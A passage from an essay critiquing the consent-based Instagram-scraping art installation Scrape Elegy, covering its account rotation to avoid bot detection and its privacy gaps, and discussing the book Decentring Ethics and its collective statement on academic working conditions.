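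How well the defence works depends on who is objecting, and Instagram would have had grounds to object. The software used nine Instagram accounts, hosted by the collaborators and the gallery's curators, and switched accounts between visitors. In *The Technical*, another part of their article, Bush and Lim explain that they needed several accounts because Instagram's anti-bot software detects algorithms running on the platform. They also state that the work follows Instagram's community guidelines. Those guidelines mostly cover what people post, but Instagram's terms of use forbid automated collection without permission. According to the university's description, the software used Instagram's API, a set of tools that lets one program request data from another. That suggests official access, but a project with official access would not normally need to rotate its accounts to avoid detection.

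Breaking a platform's rules to read people their own words, with their agreement, seems a minor offence. If critics needed a company's permission to scrape, the company could choose its critics. The visitors' interests matter more, and the makers did most things properly. They asked for consent before collecting anything, and the university published a step-by-step account of how the software worked.

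The work's privacy protections still had gaps. The makers describe no check that visitors entered their own handles, so a visitor could apparently have listened to captions from an ex-partner's or a boss's public account. Friends and relatives who appear in captions had not agreed to their use. Bush and Lim write that the work does not retain visitors' data, but the privacy statement promised only to keep no record of handles and to delete the other data when the exhibition ended. Captions from an October visit could therefore have stayed on the server until December. The statement also didn't mention that the text went to Microsoft's servers to be converted to speech, though the university's longer explanation did. These gaps are not alarming for an art installation, but a work about careless data collection could easily have deleted each recording as the visitor left.

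Asking for consent also makes the work less like the scraping it is about. Most people dislike scraping because someone does it without telling them, whereas visitors to *Scrape Elegy* know exactly when it happens and get a funny five minutes in return. The team could hardly have scraped strangers in secret to make the point, but the work can still honestly show that a scraper needs only a username to start on a public account.

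### Decentring Ethics

The group's work led to *Decentring Ethics* (2025), a book edited by Bartlett, Pfefferkorn and Sunde and published free online by Open Humanities Press. Bush co-wrote the collective statement at the end with the editors and Sumner.

The book's central claim is that AI ethics relies too heavily on rules written by governments and companies, and that artists practise another kind of ethics. The editors start from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between "hard ethics", which shapes the law, and "soft ethics", which concerns what people should do beyond what the law requires. Floridi thinks soft ethics works only where good regulation already exists, as in the European Union. The editors find this too narrow. Their "decentred" ethics does not treat Western ideas as universal, and counts animals, ecosystems and machines as participants in ethical life alongside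 humans. It develops through particular relationships and situations, and the editors think artists already work this way.

"AI art as method", the book's subtitle, therefore includes any art that works with computation or responds to it, not just pictures from an image generator. *Scrape Elegy* easily fits this definition, although it picks most of its captions at random and its only obvious AI is the voice.

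One of the editors' examples, Nora Al-Badri's *Babylonian Vision* (2020), shows both the appeal of the approach and its main weakness. The artist trained an AI model and kept its source material obscure, which protected her from copyright claims by museums. Bartlett and colleagues use the case to argue that transparency is not always ethical. They add that secrecy by technology companies and governments is different because it is often self-serving. They are probably right, but a company would also call its secrecy justified, and somebody has to decide between its claim and the artist's. A general rule about who must disclose what, and to whom, would help.

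In their introduction, which Bush did not write, Bartlett and colleagues also say they want to counter "ethics-washing", or talking about ethics to look responsible without changing what one does. They present the closing statement as opposing a similar habit among academics of theorising about ethics without practising it at work.

The statement is about working conditions as much as AI. Bush and the other four wrote that precarious employment, short-term funding, ill health and caring responsibilities often kept them from working as they wished. They objected that institutions expect art for nothing or on "shoe-string budgets", and asked for artistic work to have the same standing as other research. They preferred to call their work collective, because they thought universities use the word "interdisciplinary" to hide who holds the power. In a collective, as they described it, artists and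 curators can set the research agenda, and the group slows down when a member's life becomes unstable. They admitted that they had met at all hours, across time zones, to keep the work going, which is hard to distinguish from the overwork they were criticising.

Bush's position illustrates the argument about hierarchy. They were a program manager, a job that universities usually treat as supporting other people's research, but in AAIDE they made the work and wrote it up. The statement does not explain how a collective should divide money or settle disagreements, which is where hierarchies tend to return.

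It also sits awkwardly with some of Bush's earlier writing. The five authors call a code of ethics a finished chapter and decentred ethics "a working document", open to change as relationships change. In 2020 Bush and Leins wanted emergency surveillance to have a legal end date. Such a date is useful because nobody can renegotiate it when the next crisis comes. The five authors accept that fixed frameworks are useful up to a point, so the two positions can coexist, but they do not say where that point is. Visitors to *Scrape Elegy* gave their handles in reliance on a written privacy statement, and they could fairly have complained if the team had rewritten it halfway through the exhibition.
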